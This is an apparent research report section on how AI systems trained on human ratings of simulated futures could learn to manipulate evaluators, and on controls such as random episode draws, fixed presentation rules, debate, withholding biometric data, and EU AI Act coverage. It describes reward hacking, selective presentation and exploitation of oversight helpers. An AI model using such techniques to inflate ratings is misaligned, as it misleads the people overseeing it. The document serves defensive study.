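The most direct control is to stop using ratings to train the generator. One system proposes futures and is trained towards higher ratings. A separate system, the generator, forecasts and renders those futures, and its developers either leave it unchanged or reward it only for accuracy. Training can then no longer raise ratings by changing how the futures are presented. In the earlier television example, the simulator's chance of wrongly showing a good outcome would stay the same.

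Wen and colleagues' results give some support to the accuracy reward, since their text model misled people far less often when they rewarded correct answers instead of approval. But developers need something to measure accuracy against. They can compare a generator's forecasts with last year's events in towns it has never seen, but not with a society 50 years from now. An accurate generator can still be selective about which episodes it shows, so somebody else has to choose them.

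The rewarded system keeps some influence if it picks which future to simulate, because it will tend to propose futures that the generator overestimates. Take the earlier search among 100 futures whose true values have a spread of one point, and suppose the generator's errors have a spread of half a point. The winning future will be rated about 2.8 points above average but will actually be 2.2 points above it. This is a modest loss, since a perfect generator would give 2.5 points.

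A second, independently built generator could measure this leak. If new evaluators saw the winning futures through the second generator, their ratings would average 2.2, and the drop of 0.6 would show how much the first generator's errors contributed. However, two generators trained on the same footage may share errors, so the true leak could be larger. Proposals should also reach the generator in a fixed form, such as a list of policies and budgets, so that the rewarded system's wording can't affect the scenery.

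Separation requires a second system. The generator also can't learn from evaluators' legitimate complaints, such as that a scene was confusing, unless developers collect those complaints separately.

### Drawing episodes after the future is fixed

To prevent selective sampling, the developer can store the forecast where nobody can alter it, then use an unpredictable random number to pick the episodes. The forecast has to be stored first, because otherwise the developer could tailor it to the chosen episodes. An auditor keeps a record of every draw, including any the evaluator didn't see.

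Random draws are fair but often miss rare harms. If one resident in fifty does very badly, an evaluator has to visit 149 random residents for a 95% chance of meeting one. That takes about 25 hours at ten minutes per visit.

Extra draws from the bad outcomes solve this problem. The developer divides the forecast days or residents into groups, draws from each group, and weights the ratings by the group's size. In the earlier example of future X, where 95% of days are worth +1 and the rest −10, one day from each group is enough to recover the true average:

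0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

The unweighted average of those two days is −4.5, and an evaluator who saw one of each might well treat them as equally common. It is therefore safer to have her rate each episode separately and to weight the ratings afterwards.

However, a weighted average of days can't distinguish a town where everyone has an occasional terrible day from one where the same few people have all of them. Showing several days from the same person's life would help. The developer also has to decide which outcomes count as bad, and a harm that the forecast doesn't record gets no extra draws. A third party, such as a group of residents, could request further episodes, much as Scottish planning authorities agree the viewpoints for pictures of wind farms. None of these measures would protect an evaluator from a future in which every street had been designed to impress visitors.

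### Fixing style, order, length and viewpoint

Even with randomly drawn episodes, a generator could use music, light, pacing or a well-chosen last scene to raise the rating. The developer can write rules for these before training and apply them to every simulated future. If the rules permit only one rendering, the system gains nothing from picking the best version. Partial rules also reduce the gain. In the earlier example of 25 features worth up to 0.2 points each, fixing 20 of them cuts the largest possible gain from five points to one.

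There is fairly good evidence that order and playback speed affect people's judgments. The idea that fixing them would make evaluators of simulated futures more accurate is an inference from that evidence.

One style can suit some futures better than others. Grey winter light, for example, hurts the appeal of a future known mainly for its parks more than that of one with comfortable flats. Developers could render each future under several sets of rules and check whether the ranking changes. The rules should fix the camera, music and editing, but street noise should depend on the forecast, because a city without cars should sound quieter than one full of them.

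Even with fixed rules, the evaluator still tends to judge by the best moment. Rating each episode as soon as it ends would make her rely less on a selective memory of the whole visit.

### Stating frequencies and omissions

A visitor can't learn from ten episodes how common each kind of life is or what she hasn't seen. A short written statement can provide this information by giving the number of residents in the forecast, the method of choosing episodes, the share of residents with each main outcome, and the subjects that the simulation leaves out. Someone other than the rewarded system should write it from the stored forecast.

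The statement would give a sceptical evaluator the information needed to discount flattering evidence, including how many episodes the presenter could choose from. It might also partly offset the description-experience gap, since the evaluator would both read the odds and see samples.

But people often know a fact without using it. The students in the cold-water experiment, for example, knew how long each trial lasted but didn't use that knowledge. Wei and colleagues also found no clear sign that disclosure protected people's opinions.

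Given Hogarth and Soyer's results, a fast simulation may work better than a page of percentages. The evaluator could watch a hundred simulated lives on a screen, each shown as a dot that changes colour if the person loses their home or falls ill. This would let the evaluator experience how often these events happen, with little detail for anyone to embellish.

The developer can also check whether the evaluator has taken in the information by asking her, before she gives her rating, how many residents out of a hundred lose their homes. If she answers two and the forecast is twenty, she would be rating a different future from the one forecast. The statement and the question take only a few minutes, so they are worth including even if their effect is small.

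### Letting an opposing system choose episodes

A second AI system could earn reward for finding episodes that lower the rating or favour a rival future. Both systems would draw on the same stored forecast and have the same number of minutes. The second system would act somewhat like an opposing lawyer, which approval training lacks. This control targets omissions in particular, because the second system gains by showing whatever the first left out.

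AI safety researchers have studied a similar idea called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about passages they couldn't read were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing from only one.

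These results are encouraging, but the debates were in text and concerned claims that were either true or false. It's also unclear whether the results would hold for much more capable debaters. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into so many steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, though its guarantee depends on assumptions about the arguments.

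*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic. It argues that many alignment methods use helper systems to train or check a main system, and that these methods fail if the main system can exploit the helpers. It rates debate as high-risk because the main system has a moderate ability to exploit its helpers and a strong incentive to do so. The rating is a judgment about debate in general, not a measurement.

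Opposed selection has another problem in simulations: it shows extremes, not frequencies. Suppose that in a future Z, unlike future X, only one day in a thousand is terrible. An average day is worth 0.45 in X and 0.989 in Z. For both futures, one system would show five good days and the other would show five terrible ones, so an evaluator would also need the frequencies in writing to tell the futures apart.

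In a debate, both systems would also have an incentive to play on the evaluator's emotions, one with charm and the other with horror. The experiment with simulated older selves gives little reason to expect these effects to cancel out, so any rules on style should apply to both sides. Debate also doubles the number of episodes to render and watch.

### Keeping gaze and pulse from the generator

A headset has to track the wearer's head, but the generator doesn't need her pulse or pupil size. The device can withhold those readings and send only her position, speech and deliberate actions. Developers should also leave the readings out of the training data, because a generator can learn from recorded reactions which scenes please people, even if it receives no readings during later visits.

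Withholding physiological readings is mostly a precaution, because Wei and colleagues' small study couldn't show how much the readings themselves added. If they add little, withholding them would barely reduce accuracy.

Gaze and physiological data have two legitimate uses to protect. Some headsets save computing power by drawing sharply only where the wearer is looking, and they can do this on the device without sending the generator any record of what she looked at. Physiological readings could also reveal distress or nausea. A separate monitor could check for these, and its only power would be to stop the session.

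An evaluator would still reveal a lot by talking and by walking towards some things and away from others. A program can also steer people without reacting to them, as the fixed schedules in the reward-scheduling competition showed.

### Limiting the search and checking later

Training can still find the remaining gaps, so developers can also limit how hard it searches. They can stop training after a set number of rounds, or penalise the system for moving far from its behaviour before training. They can also pick at random among the candidates that seem good enough, as Armstrong suggests.

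Limits on selection don't automatically reduce the share of a high rating that comes from presentation. In the earlier example where value and presentation effect had equal spreads, the best-rated of 100 candidates scored about 3.5 points above average, and half of that came from presentation. A random pick from the top tenth would score about 2.5 points above average, with half still coming from presentation, because the limit reduces the real improvement as much as the misleading part.

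A limit helps more when large presentation effects are easier to find than large improvements, because the highest ratings then go mostly to misleading candidates. This seems likely for simulations, since it is easier to make a town look charming than to make it a better place to live.

Developers can check during training whether the system is learning to raise its ratings through presentation. After each round, one group of evaluators sees the system's chosen presentations, and a separate group sees neutral presentations of the same futures. If the first group's ratings have risen by 0.5 points and the second group's by 0.1, the presentation gain, which is the difference between the two groups' ratings, has grown by 0.4, and developers should stop training. The second group's ratings must not be used in training, or the system will learn to score well on those too.

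A stronger measure is to train without ratings. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of imitation learning, in which a system copies examples, as low to medium, mainly because the system has little incentive to exploit its helpers. A generator that learns only from recorded video would fall in this category.

Where possible, the best protection is to check ratings against real outcomes. For a new bus route, the developer could compare evaluators' ratings with those of passengers a year after it opens. If evaluators overrated every route by the same amount, the ranking would still be right. If they overrated the routes that the system had optimised by more than the others, that would be a warning sign. A weaker check is to ask evaluators for their ratings again after a few months, which would give some of the immediate persuasion time to fade.

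Cities normally build only the bus routes that evaluators approve, so nobody learns whether the evaluators wrongly rejected a good one. To find out, a city could occasionally build a small rejected route, chosen at random. Even so, if evaluators judged bus routes well, that would be weak evidence that they could judge a society 50 years from now.

### Restricting evaluators to small inputs

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has made an argument that would rule out immersive visits. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives William Saunders's interpretation of it. Christiano proposed training an AI system on the judgments of an overseer who splits hard questions into parts and delegates them to many copies of herself. The danger is that a copy might be corrupted by an input such as a misleading philosophical argument, a threat,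 or an image that exploits a flaw in human perception.

Even a very rare danger becomes likely at this scale. If one input in a million corrupts a copy, a million inputs have a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and the corrupted copy could then pass the problem on to others.

Christiano's answer was low-bandwidth oversight, in which each copy can see only inputs from a set small enough to verify in advance. He speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders equates this range to phrases of two to seven words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale image.

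A visit to a simulated future far exceeds that limit. Choosing among 10³⁰ inputs takes about 100 bits of information, while one uncompressed frame of 720p video contains about 22 million. A one-page summary also exceeds the limit, so the argument counts against ordinary textual feedback as well as experiential feedback, though a short text is much easier to check.

The main objection, which Saunders credits to Wei Dai, is that people know more than they can put into words. They use this implicit knowledge when they see a whole task, but can't use much of it when they see only fragments. Christiano accepts, for example, that an overseer who sees only small pieces of a text will translate it less well. This problem is especially serious for experiential feedback, because the purpose of simulating an afternoon is to get a reaction that the evaluator couldn't have worked out from a list of facts.

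Christiano thinks small inputs can still support some complex judgments. He described a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defend that claim with simpler ones about lines and angles. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, he believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

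The game works because the answer depends on the pixels. Similarly, a dispute about whether a resident is lonely could depend on how many people she spoke to on Tuesday, which an auditor could look up in the forecast. But looking up details like this can't settle how it would feel to live her life.

As a compromise, developers could let evaluators go through the full visit but train the AI system only on their answers to specific questions, such as whether the clinic had a queue. Auditors could compare those answers with the forecast. The evaluators' overall impressions would go to the people choosing a future and would not be used in training. This wouldn't meet Christiano's standard, because a manipulative scene could still affect the evaluator, but training would do much less to encourage such scenes. Developers would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the system based on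 evaluators' overall impressions, since that would again reward pleasing evaluators.

### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a) applies when four conditions are met:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
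4. The resulting decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the ban has been in force since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment to the Act didn't weaken it. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the amendment adds two prohibitions from 2 December 2026, including one on non-consensual intimate material.

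Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, gives virtual reality as an example of technology that could make manipulation easier, because it allows "a higher degree of control of what stimuli are presented".

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give examples similar to those in this report, including drawing attention to one thing to stop people noticing another, altering people's sense of time, and using background sound or images to change their mood. The guidelines aren't binding, and the examples count as violations only if all four conditions hold.

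A system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the central worry about approval training. The Commission makes an allowance for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable steps to prevent likely harm, so good controls might also strengthen a developer's legal position.

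The fourth condition is harder to meet because an evaluator who overrates a simulated town usually suffers no significant harm herself. The article also covers harm to other people, so it could apply if her manipulated judgment led a city to adopt a dangerous plan, but there would have to be a plausible causal link. The Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

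The EU AI Act probably gives evaluators inside a developer's training process little protection while a system is still in development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a system reaches the market or goes into service. The European Commission says developers may experiment at this stage with techniques that could count as manipulative in a consumer product. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, so a paid session in the developer's own laboratory probably doesn't qualify. Other laws, including those on data protection, still apply.

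The legal position may change once the company regularly uses the generator internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. He argues that the Act can therefore cover systems that a company never releases, though he calls this an open question. On his reading, the generator could be covered even if the unfinished AI system it is used to train is exempt.

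Article 2(6) also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and doesn't cover product-oriented research. If so, a university could build a manipulative generator purely to study its effects on volunteers, but a company that used one to improve a commercial assistant couldn't rely on this exemption. He also says it is unclear which stages of training Article 2(8) exempts. The Act applies to a product once it is on the market, so the public would have more protection than the developer's evaluators when both rate the same simulations.

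Article 5(1)(f) separately bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include virtual spaces, contractors and volunteers, and it lists eye tracking and heartbeats among the relevant data. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. The research exclusions apply here too, but a developer who withholds physiological data from the generator wouldn't have to rely on them or argue about whether predicting approval from pupil size counts as inferring an emotion.

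Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools generally counts as high-risk, so it carries legal duties but is not banned. The 2026 amendment postponed those duties by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### The missing experiment

To measure the format difference, researchers need four groups of evaluators:

| | Neutral presentation | Optimised presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A | B |
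| Simulation | C | D |

If each letter stands for the group's average rating, the presentation gain is B − A in text and D − C in simulation. The format difference is (D − C) − (B − A), which statisticians call an interaction.

Researchers need to know the true quality of each future to tell whether evaluators are judging it well. The simplest solution is to invent a town in which a published formula gives the value of each resident's day, based on factors such as health, sleep and company. Evaluators would know the formula and earn more for accurate ratings. The formula removes disagreements about values, but these are a large part of judging a real future. A smaller follow-up could therefore use disguised real towns whose residents have reported their life satisfaction.

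The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Researchers store the complete record of each town and write the rules for neutral presentations.
2. They train one generator to write descriptions and another to build simulations, rewarding both for evaluators' ratings.
3. They test the trained generators on new towns and new people, whom they assign to the four groups at random.
4. Everyone rates a town, then answers questions about how common its main outcomes are.

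The two generators should receive the same number of human ratings in training. Giving them equal amounts of computation instead would test something different, because the text generator could then try far more versions. Both comparisons are worth running, but the researchers should decide in advance which is the main one.

Detecting a difference between two groups takes roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

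people in each, where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.2, n is about 390. The format difference involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so the researchers need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or over 3,100 in total. An interaction of 0.1, about the size of political video's advantage over its transcript, would take more than 12,500.

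The table shows four possible results, with invented gains in standard deviations.

| Gain in text | Gain in simulation | Format difference | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | Experiential feedback is more open to manipulation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Both formats are open to it, so returning to text wouldn't help |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Textual feedback is more open to manipulation |
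| 0 | 0 | 0 | Evaluators resisted, or the training was too weak to find anything |

Even if the measured format difference were zero, the formats could still differ, because with 780 people in each group the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either way. The towns should also be mediocre. If neutral simulations already scored nine out of ten, optimised ones would have little room to score higher, and simulation would look safer than it is.

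A positive format difference wouldn't by itself be a reason to prefer text. Suppose that ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4 after a neutral text and 0.7 after a neutral simulation, and that optimisation reduces these figures to 0.3 and 0.5. Simulation loses more accuracy than text, but even an optimised simulation is a better guide than a neutral text. The researchers can make this comparison only if they know the towns' true quality. They should also look for groups of evaluators with unusually large gains, since an average can hide a susceptible minority.

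Training several generators in each format would show how much the results vary from run to run. With only one per format, the simulation generator might do better just because its training happened to go well, and adding participants wouldn't rule that out.

The same design can test the controls. Researchers would add a group that sees optimised simulations with one control in place, such as random episodes or a fixed style, and compare its ratings with those of group D. Each added group would need about 390 people to detect an effect of 0.2. The control has to be in place during training as well as in the final test, because a generator that can no longer choose the episodes may learn to influence ratings more through lighting or dialogue. Testing every combination of seven controls would take 128 versions, so the best two to test first are separating the generator from the reward and drawing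 episodes at random. These remove the incentive to make a future look better than it would be and the easiest way of doing so.
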